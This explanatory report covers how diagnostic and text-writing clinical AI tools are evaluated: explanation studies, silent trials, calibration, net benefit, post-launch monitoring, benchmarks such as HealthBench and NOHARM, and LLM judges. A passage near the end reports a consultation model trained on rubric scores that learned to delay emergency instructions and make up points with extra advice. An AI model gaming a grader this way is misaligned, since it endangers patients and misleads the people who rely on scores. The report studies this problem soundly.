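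The heatmaps contained the information clinicians needed to spot the model's errors. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Michigan Engineering describes a patient without pneumonia whose heatmap marked areas outside the lungs, and some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. To reject the diagnosis, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted areas were bone and realise that bone is not evidence of pneumonia. She also had to conclude that the model was wrong, when she could just as easily have assumed that the heatmap was imprecise.

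Heatmaps added little to accuracy in another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight (15.7%) rated at low risk of bias in the review.

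Stored examples had more varied effects. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from 65 images of the head. The participants worked first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and its explanation, with at least a day between rounds. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The final improvement was not significant, and since the explanations always came last, practice could account for some of it.

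Six participants did better with explanations than with the model's estimate alone, two of them by about a week, and four did worse. One of those who improved wrote that seeing where the model was looking had increased their trust. Another participant lost interest in the model's predictions and stopped looking at them, and their error rose by 4.4 days. Participants who said the explanations were helpful tended to be those who improved, but age, experience and prior attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit. On average, explanations made participants slightly more confident but did not significantly change their trust in the model or how appropriately they relied on it.

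### Experiments with written reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues found a larger benefit from text. They gave each of 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with a short description and one or two scans per case, and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.

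| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Share of correct diagnoses they followed | Share of wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

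Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. They did better than that group at least partly because they received better advice, as asking GPT-4 to reason step by step had also made it right in 16 cases instead of 15. Each format also produced few wrong diagnoses, only four in the step-by-step group, and GPT-4 did not get all the same cases wrong in every format.

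One more correct answer in 20 would probably not explain the whole 7.2-point gap between the two groups. When the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. But when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 90% with the diagnosis alone and 96% with the list, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. That comparison is fairer, but it leaves out the cases where the choice of format mattered most.

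The list did badly for two reasons that are hard to separate. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, more often than in the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. In three of the seven cases, though, the correct diagnosis was second on the list, so a radiologist who weighed the options could have chosen it.

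### Why the results differ

The sonographers were less able to judge what they saw than Spitzer's radiologists, who were doing something close to their ordinary work. Sonographers normally work out fetal age by measuring the head, and nobody had trained them to estimate it by eye, so they had little basis for deciding whether two patches of an image were alike in a way that mattered. One wrote that the highlighted boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image".

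Written reasoning is also easier to check than a heatmap. A radiologist can compare "numerous hepatic masses" with the scan and the case description, but has to interpret a bright patch before having a claim to check. This may be why text helped more. It does not explain why radiologists still followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses, all of which came with faulty reasoning. Some may have reached the same wrong answer on their own, and others may have found the reasoning persuasive.

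Explanations can make errors harder to catch. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which clinicians made worse decisions when the software's incorrect predictions came with explanations. A plausible reason may make a wrong answer more convincing.

Jabbour's study gives the clearest evidence on spotting errors, because it deliberately included wrong predictions and varied only whether clinicians saw an explanation. None of the studies described here tests written reasoning as cleanly. Such a test would record doctors' own diagnoses first, then give them the same wrong diagnosis with and without the model's reasons.

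### When explanations disagree

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor substitute for such tests. The 39 nurses and physicians in Brown and colleagues' study said all three explanation formats increased their trust in the model, attributions most of all. But they saw only five cases, and a specialist had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, as the model predicted. The study therefore measured how explanations affect trust only in cases without false alarms.

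Clinicians also tend to like explanations that match their own thinking. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about software that suggests which treatment programme a patient needs. The psychologists valued a display of the evidence for and against each suggestion because it resembled their own reasoning. Such a display makes a tool easier to use, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the suggestion is right, since the clinician and the model can make the same mistake.

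Two post-hoc methods can explain the same prediction differently. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses examples of this from a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For one patient, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the second method did not list that sign. For another patient, both methods listed the vital sign that later triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

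Most participants did not mind the disagreement as long as the alert was accurate. One nurse said she would take any warning seriously and work out for herself what was wrong with the patient. This is sensible, because examining the patient tests the prediction more directly than studying the explanation does. Others wanted more from the explanation. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth", and an intensive-care doctor said that information out of context could make him less certain.

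Rahman and colleagues chose only cases with correct alerts, to test whether clinicians would dismiss a good prediction because of a poor explanation. Nurses on a ward do not know in advance which alerts are correct, and the researchers did not ask participants what they would make of two conflicting explanations for a false alarm.

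## How should a diagnostic AI tool be tested before and during use?

A nurse who cannot tell a false alert from a true one depends on tests that others ran before the tool reached her ward. Testers usually start with old records and move in stages to live patients, because the tool's errors can't harm patients until someone acts on its output.

| Test | Question it answers | Errors it can catch | What it cannot show |
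|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Does the model work on other patients from the population it learned from? | Overfitting | Whether it works anywhere else |
| External validation | Does it work on patients from another place or time? | Reliance on one hospital's habits or equipment | Whether it works at hospitals outside the test |
| Local validation | Does it work on this hospital's past patients? | An unsuitable alert threshold; predicted risks that are too high or too low here | Whether the live record system will supply the same data |
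| Silent trial | Does it work on live data? | Missing inputs, wrong file formats, too many alerts | How staff will respond |
| Small supervised live study | Can staff use it safely? | Misread outputs, ignored alerts, extra work | Whether patients do better |
| Randomised trial | Do patients do better with the tool than without it? | An accurate tool that changes nothing or does harm | Rare harms; the effect of later versions |
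| Monitoring after launch | Does it still work? | Drift and faults that follow software updates | What would have happened without the tool |

A hospital that buys a finished tool usually joins this sequence at local validation, while one that builds its own has to complete every step. At Duke's innovation institute, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*, clinical experts choose the outcome and set targets relative to current practice before anyone builds a model. Developers then test the model on past patients and, where possible, on more recent patients and patients at Duke's community hospitals. Finally, they test it in silent mode.

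Old records can make a tool look better than it will be in use. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower on live data than on past records. One possible reason is that some data in the hospital's research database were not available to the live system when it made its predictions. For example, a database might file a blood result under the time the nurse drew the sample, even though the laboratory didn't report it until an hour later.

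### A silent trial in Toronto

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed completely on its first live data. The model used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, to predict which kidneys were obstructed and would need surgery. Some of these infants recover without surgery, but have repeated scans and sometimes painful tests first. In internal validation, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

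From August to December 2020, researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children ran the model on new patients' images without showing the results to the clinical team. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

The researchers suspected several kinds of dataset shift. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84 without any change to the model.

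By then the researchers had used the trial's data to repair the system, so they needed new data to test it independently. They retrained the model on both the old and new images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys from 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.92, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 52%. Only 75 of the kidneys were obstructed, so about one in five of those the model flagged would have needed surgery.

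The second trial took place at the same hospital, so it provides little evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere. The label also has a weakness, because Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons had operated on it, which means the model partly predicts surgeons' decisions. But the surgeons never saw the model's output, so it could not influence the decisions that the researchers used to judge it.

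A silent trial has to run until it has included enough ill patients to estimate the tool's sensitivity precisely. If a tool catches 30 of 50 ill patients, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%. If it catches 300 of 500, the interval narrows to between 56% and 64%. A clinic that sees two cases a week would need almost five years to reach 500.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of these trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported AUROC and similar measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against diagnoses established in the clinic. No formal guidelines exist for running silent trials, though Project CANAIRI, an international group, is writing guidance. Melissa McCradden, who leads the group and co-authored the Toronto paper, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines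 for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

### Live studies and randomised trials

Once the tool has passed a silent trial, a few clinicians can use it under supervision. On one ward, a senior doctor might review every patient the tool assesses, while an observer records how long staff take to deal with each alert and why they override some. The hospital can then change the display or stop the study before many patients are affected. Such a study is too small to show whether the tool improves patients' outcomes.

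Randomised trials can show whether a tool improves diagnosis, as MASAI did for cancer detection in breast screening. But a trial tests one version of a tool in particular clinics, and a later update could change the result. Such trials are also uncommon. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial introducing a collection of articles, notes that most of the articles did not reach silent testing or prospective trials.

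### Reading the results

A calibration plot compares predicted risks with actual outcomes. Researchers group patients by predicted risk and plot the share of each group who had the disease against the group's average predicted risk. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the predictions were too low.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. In 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, its AUROC was 0.91. But its calibration curve was almost entirely above the diagonal, and there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. The curve is more informative than the average error, because a model can overestimate risk for some patients and underestimate it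 for others, and these errors can cancel out in the average. Recalibration, which rescales the predictions to fit local data, can correct ADNEX's underestimation without changing how it ranks patients.

An overall figure can also hide poor performance in one group of patients. Tuttle and colleagues' Boston test of Epic's newer sepsis model, which gave an AUROC of 0.86 when they counted each stay once, produced these results by age:

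| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 23% | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 16% | 0.86 (0.85–0.88) |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 14% | 0.75 (0.72–0.77) |

The model was worst at ranking patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because the confidence interval for this group does not overlap with the others. At the same alert threshold, the model missed about two thirds of the septic patients under 34 and flagged about a third of the patients over 69 without sepsis. The figure for younger patients is less certain because there were only 54 cases, of which the model detected 19. The true sensitivity for this group could be anywhere from about 23% to 49%.

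A tool can also look better than it is when tested on a small group. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, and take the high sensitivity in every subgroup as support for the model's safety. But only six of the girls' kidneys were obstructed. For six successes out of six, a standard exact calculation gives an interval from 54% to 100%.

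Hospitals also need to translate error rates into workload. In the 2021 Michigan study of the original Epic model, 6,971 hospital stays triggered an alert. The study covered ten months, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which works out to about 23 newly flagged patients a day, about three of whom had sepsis. If a nurse spent ten minutes checking each patient, that would take nearly four hours a day, not counting any repeat alerts.

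### Is the tool worth acting on?

These measures can disagree about which tool is better. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models for prostate cancer, one of which had the higher AUROC but was less well calibrated. Net benefit combines the consequences of both kinds of error in one number:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the lowest risk at which one would act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains p with a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. She should order a biopsy when the risk is at least 10%. At that threshold she accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so each unnecessary biopsy counts as a ninth of a true positive. This weight is p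 / (1 − p), or 0.1 / 0.9.

The original Epic model produced 219 true and 1,587 false alerts per 10,000 stays at Michigan. With a p of 10%, its net benefit per 10,000 stays is 219 − 1,587 / 9, or about 43. That is as good as finding 43 septic patients with no false alarms. The alternatives are to act on all 10,000 patients, 664 of whom have sepsis, or on none.

| Risk at which one would act (p) | Acting on the model's alerts | Acting on everyone | Acting on no one | Best choice |
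|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 135 | 173 | 0 | Everyone |
| 10% | 43 | −373 | 0 | The model |
| 15% | −61 | −984 | 0 | No one |

The model is the best choice only when p is between about 5.4%, the risk of sepsis in patients without an alert, and 12.1%, the risk in patients with one. If p is below that range, even patients without an alert are at high enough risk to justify acting, and if p is above it, the risk is too low even in patients with an alert. The right choice therefore depends on what acting involves. A bedside check takes little time, so a hospital might accept 19 unnecessary checks to find one septic patient. That corresponds to a p of 5%, and the hospital would do better to check everyone. If doctors required a risk of at least 15% before giving antibiotics, an alert alone would not justify treatment. These results apply to the alert threshold of 6 used at Michigan, and a different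 threshold would change the counts.

Accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, does not show any of this. The model classified 7,968 of the 10,000 stays correctly (80%). A tool that never raised an alert would be correct for about 93% but would miss every patient with sepsis. Using accuracy treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to setting p at 50%. Accuracy can also fall when a model improves. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its predicted risks became more correct, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold dropped.

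Hospitals often choose an alert threshold to reach a target sensitivity. Kwong and colleagues aimed for 90% because a missed obstruction could do serious harm. Van Calster and colleagues object that such a target can imply very different values of p, depending on how common the disease is and how many false alarms the model raises. They prefer to start from the harms and benefits of treatment. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. Among 100 patients with a 10% risk of heart attack, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one side effect, so p is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, p would be 5%.

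People can reasonably disagree about p. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX, but its net benefit was higher than that of either alternative across the whole range, despite its poor calibration, so nobody has to settle on a single threshold. Net benefit assumes that staff act on every alert, and it leaves out the time they spend on alerts unless p accounts for it. It also applies only to tools that give a risk or a yes-or-no answer, not to those that produce free text.

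### Monitoring after launch

A tool that passed every test can still get worse when a laboratory changes its equipment or a hospital starts admitting different patients. Staff can track:

- inputs, such as patients' ages and the share of missing blood results
- outputs, such as the number of alerts per shift
- accuracy, including PPV, sensitivity and calibration for each group of patients
- use, such as how often clinicians follow, override or mute an alert.

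A tool's inputs and outputs are available immediately, but changes in them can be hard to interpret. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (2024) cites a 43% rise in sepsis alerts during the COVID-19 outbreak, which could have more than one cause, as described earlier. Measuring accuracy takes longer because someone has to establish the diagnoses. For radiology, *RAISE* (2023) suggests comparing the tool's output with later diagnoses in the health record, or having experts review recent cases without seeing the output. The reviewers need to include some patients whom the tool did not flag in order to find cases it missed.

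Hospitals should decide in advance what would make them intervene. An example plan in *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, calls for a review of calibration and subgroup AUROC every three months. It also requires that the model be validated again if its AUROC falls below 0.72 or the frequency of the condition shifts by more than 10%.

Slow drift is hard to see in any single review. If a model's predictions add up to 10 cases in a week but 12 occur, the difference could easily be chance. After 20 such weeks, there would be 40 more cases than predicted, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Cumulative sum (CUSUM) methods keep a running total of these differences and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. A lower limit detects drift sooner but causes more false alarms.

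### When a successful alert looks like a mistake

Treatment makes monitoring harder because it can prevent the event that the tool predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment, and misses ten others who deteriorate. Its PPV is 40% and its sensitivity is 80%. If doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 40 from deteriorating, only 20 alerts will look correct in the records. The PPV will appear to be 20% and the sensitivity 67%, although the model is as accurate as before.

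Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* and found that it could make PPV look about 65% lower than it was, and sensitivity about 40% lower. They warn that a hospital could respond by changing or abandoning a model that works. Retraining the model on the new records could also be dangerous, because it might learn that the patients it used to flag are at low risk, much as the pneumonia model described earlier learned that asthma was protective.

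A hospital could avoid the problem by hiding the output for a random sample of patients, but that is hard to justify once clinicians rely on the tool. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the alerts prevented and adding them back. In the example, the 20 prevented cases would restore the PPV to 40%. To make that estimate, the hospital must know how well the treatment works for these patients and account for everything that affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates. No test can confirm that it has accounted for everything. The method also works only for tools that make one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for sepsis models that update their scores every 15 minutes.

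Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a CUSUM method that accounts for the effect of treatment under certain assumptions. Their simulations suggest that a failing model can take longer to detect when clinicians trust it too much. This is probably because they then treat almost everyone it flags, which leaves few untreated patients to check its predictions against.

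The bias can also run in the opposite direction if an alert prompts the orders that count towards the Sepsis-3 definition. Hospitals therefore need to work out how treatment affects the outcome they measure before they interpret a change in PPV.

Few hospitals seem to monitor their tools this carefully. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had a plan for surveillance after launch. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 studies on evaluating clinical AI after development, and not all of them involved tools in live use. Monitoring was more useful when a hospital had a procedure for correcting the problems it found.

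### What should a published study report?

Researchers have agreed on checklists for most of these stages. Four are reporting guidelines, which list what researchers should disclose. Another, PROBAST+AI, helps readers judge whether a study's methods are likely to have biased its results.

| Guideline | Type of study | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or validating a prediction model | Where the data came from, sample size, missing data, how the model calculates its predictions, fairness |
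| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | The AI test and the reference test, the time between them, and what happened to each patient |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small early studies in live use | How clinicians used the tool, safety problems, changes made during the study |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | The version of the tool, how staff supplied its inputs, the skills users needed, an analysis of errors |
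| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Appraisal of prediction-model studies | Participants and data, predictors, outcome, analysis |

PROBAST+AI has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool, lists some of these questions, including whether each input would be available at the time of use and how researchers defined and timed the outcome. Those two questions would have drawn attention to two weaknesses of the original Epic model, its use of antibiotic orders as an input and of billing codes as a label. A high risk of bias in any one of the tool's four areas gives the whole evaluation a high-risk rating.

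Published studies often leave out information that a hospital would need. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* found that, among 30 studies of models for oesophageal cancer treatment, the median study met 65% of the TRIPOD+AI criteria and only 17% considered fairness. None of the studies in *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure* explained its sample size, and about half did not report whether data were missing or how they handled missing data. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST because many studies reported too little on topics such as data leakage and calibration to be fully assessed with the AI version.

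Some low reporting scores are partly unfair. The machine-learning studies in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* met an average of 28% of the TRIPOD+AI checklist, but many of them probably appeared before it existed. Olsen's *Few randomized clinical trials have been conducted for healthcare machine learning tools* describes an older review in which none of 41 trials fully complied with CONSORT-AI, but a trial could miss full compliance by omitting one item. A completely reported study can also be badly designed.

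A hospital choosing a product may not find the evidence it needs in published studies. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 commercial tools for reading eye images and found no peer-reviewed evidence for seven of them. Of the 131 studies on the rest, 38% were independent of the manufacturer and only 27% stated which version of the software they had tested. Without the version number, a hospital cannot tell whether the results apply to the software it would buy.

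## How can AI that writes free text be evaluated?

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to check and sign. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note that leaves out the doctor's advice to seek emergency care if the patient's chest pain returns. Every sentence in such a note may be true, so a colleague who reads it later cannot tell that anything is missing.

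### Why the usual measures break down

Sensitivity and PPV require a right answer for each case. A sepsis alert is either correct or not, but two doctors could write quite different notes about the same consultation and both could be good. Testers have to decide what a note must contain before they can count its errors.

An LLM can also answer the same question differently each time, so one run is only a sample of its behaviour. For this reason, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, ran each model ten times with each of two prompts. Vendors also change their products. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, collected notes from three commercial scribes in June and August 2026. They had no version number for any of them, so they could only date their results.

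The same LLM might draft a referral letter, suggest a diagnosis and answer a patient's message, and doing well at one task is weak evidence that it will do well at the others. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari et al., 2026) cites research finding that models wrote notes well but struggled with administrative work.

### Exams, simulated cases and blinded experts

Exam questions are the easiest test to run, because a computer can mark multiple-choice answers. The best models now get nearly all of them right. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on US licensing questions. But an exam supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, which a patient does not. Wu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' scores on such questions and the safety of their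 advice on real cases.

In a simulated case, an actor, another LLM or a written description replaces the patient. Testers know the diagnosis and can see whether the system asks the right questions. Most studies that compare doctors with AI use simulated or tidied-up cases, and the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that these studies do not establish safety in real care.

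Clinicians can also compare outputs without knowing who or what wrote them. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, 30 raters scored notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers wrote on five standard consultations. The human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality. Blinding removes prejudice for or against AI, but raters can still prefer a wrong answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians ranked three AI systems' answers to 315 cases and sometimes put an incorrect answer first.

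### Rubrics and benchmarks

A rubric is a list of criteria for one case, usually written by clinicians, with points for each. For the chest-pain note, a rubric might give five points for recording the emergency advice and three for recording the duration of the pain, and deduct four for describing an examination that never took place. The score is the share of available points that the note earns. Notes with different wording can earn the same score, but an error that no criterion covers does not affect it.

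HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. According to The Decoder, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create its 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria. An LLM does the grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores out of 100, which the company corrected on 22 September after finding that it had set up the tests wrongly:

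| Test | Content | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Health conversations with patients and professionals | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,000 difficult conversations from that set | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 34 criteria that doctors had validated, such as recognising an emergency | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | Tasks that clinicians bring to an LLM | 60.5 | 64.7 |

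Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so on HealthBench Professional OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7.

OpenAI deliberately over-represented conversations on which its own recent models had done badly, so a score of 64.7 does not show the quality a clinician would see in daily use. It also does not mean that about 65% of the answers were right. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that doctors who wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, and notes that OpenAI built the test and scored its own models on it.

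The Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) comes from ARISE, a research network led from Stanford and Harvard. Its first benchmark, NOHARM, uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much harm taking or omitting each one would cause. The model being tested writes a management plan, and several LLMs compare it with the physicians' ratings, according to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*.

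When Wu and colleagues tested 31 models in 2025, the best made at least one potentially severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. Omissions accounted for 77% of the severe errors. By comparison, a dummy program that only offered reassurance made a severe error in about 29% of cases. Eight LLMs proposed the list of actions that physicians then reviewed, so the benchmark may miss the omission of an important step that none of the eight suggested.

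Those models are now out of date. Phull (2026), Doximity's chief medical officer, says in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that the company's tool beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on an enlarged NOHARM with 1,100 scenarios, but gives no scores. Phull also says that specialised clinical tools consistently did better than general-purpose models. The study that EMARKETER describes found the opposite, with GPT scoring 88.0% on open-ended conversations and the clinical tool OpenEvidence 62.6%. Both results may be correct, because the two studies tested different products at different times. A hospital would need results for the product and task it has in mind.

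### LLMs that grade other LLMs

One vendor's scribe drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, far more than clinicians could review. An LLM judge, which grades another system's output against written criteria, is much faster. *Artificial Authority* describes one that graded a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. Its scores agreed closely with the physicians', with a correlation of about 0.82.

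Other LLM judges have done much worse. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open-weight models on German clinical texts that experts had also graded. Hospitals can run such models on their own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. Replacing the expert panel with an LLM judge changed the preferred text in 41.7% of head-to-head comparisons, while choosing by coin toss would have changed it in about half.

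The judges were also inconsistent. When the researchers showed the same two discharge summaries in the opposite order, the judges reversed between 17% and 34% of their choices, and the reversals favoured AI-written summaries over human ones. Several judges did as well as the experts on some criteria, such as how well organised a text was. The study did not include the strongest closed models, which might do better.

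A high rate of agreement between an LLM judge and clinicians can hide missed errors, just as high overall accuracy can for sepsis alerts. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine 100 notes, five of which omit an emergency instruction. A judge that passes every note agrees with clinicians on 95, and so does one that catches all five omissions but wrongly flags five good notes. The paper also cites an evaluation of a paediatric tool in which LLM judges passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

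Omissions are especially hard for LLM judges to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight designs of judge on pairs of notes built to differ by a single error. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, where chance would give 50%. Doctors don't seem to share this weakness, since in another study with planted errors they caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.

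Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are hard for an LLM judge to detect because they leave no text to check. Rewording the instructions and taking a vote among repeated runs did not help. Detection improved when the LLM listed every fact in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones.

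The judge would still miss most omissions. Suppose 154 of 1,000 notes omit something important, about the rate in the researchers' study of commercial scribes. At those detection rates, the judge would flag 57 of them, along with 52 complete notes. Of the 891 notes it passed, 97 (11%) would have an omission, compared with 15% before any checking. Real notes could give different results, because the alert thresholds that worked on the test notes did not carry over to commercial ones.

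### When the score changes the system

Developers also use judges' scores to choose between versions of a product. If the judge fails to detect missing emergency advice, a team that keeps the highest-scoring prompt may choose one that omits this advice more often. Training the scribe on the scores could have the same effect. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the judge then becomes part of the intervention, so a rising score is no longer evidence that the notes are improving.

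In one experiment, researchers trained a model for medical consultations using rubric scores. The model learned to delay decisive instructions, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. On criteria not used in training, its answers were less appropriate than before. In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge and 13.1 according to another. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

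Abou Mrad and colleagues propose testing the judge and the changed product separately. To validate the judge, a team would keep its model, prompt and rubric unchanged and have several clinicians grade the same cases without seeing its scores or one another's. The team would report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each criterion, and clinicians would review a random sample of the notes it passed. For the scribe, that review could reveal missing chest-pain advice even if the rubric did not mention it.

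The team would then compare the changed scribe with the old one on cases not used in development. The assessors would not know which version had written each note or how the judge had scored it. A small change that is easy to reverse might need only this comparison and a monitored launch, while a risky change affecting many patients would need a study in live care. If the team uses the results to revise the scribe further, it needs new cases for the next test.

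The proposal is untested, and one of its authors co-founded a company that works on clinical AI autonomy. But it deals with a common weakness. A review of 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges found that 13 had not checked the judges against any human expert.

*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI uses HealthBench to measure its progress. The more HealthBench scores influence which model OpenAI releases, the less they count as independent evidence. OpenAI says gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on other internal tests, but outsiders would need to see those tests to judge how independent they are.

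### Clinicians disagree too

Checking a judge against clinicians assumes that clinicians agree with one another. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit in which an AI system flagged possible problems in 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful. If one urologist accepts 60 of 100 flags and another accepts 30, the system's positive predictive value (PPV) is 60% or 30% depending on which urologist the researchers ask.

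General ratings of quality can be even less consistent. When two people rated each of 220 emergency department notes on a widely used scale, the correlation between their scores was 0.07, so one rater's score was almost useless for predicting the other's. Wu and colleagues report much better agreement, 95.5%, for their ratings of individual actions. But they counted three ratings as agreeing if all three fell within a three-point band on a nine-point scale, and they excluded actions whose value the raters considered uncertain.

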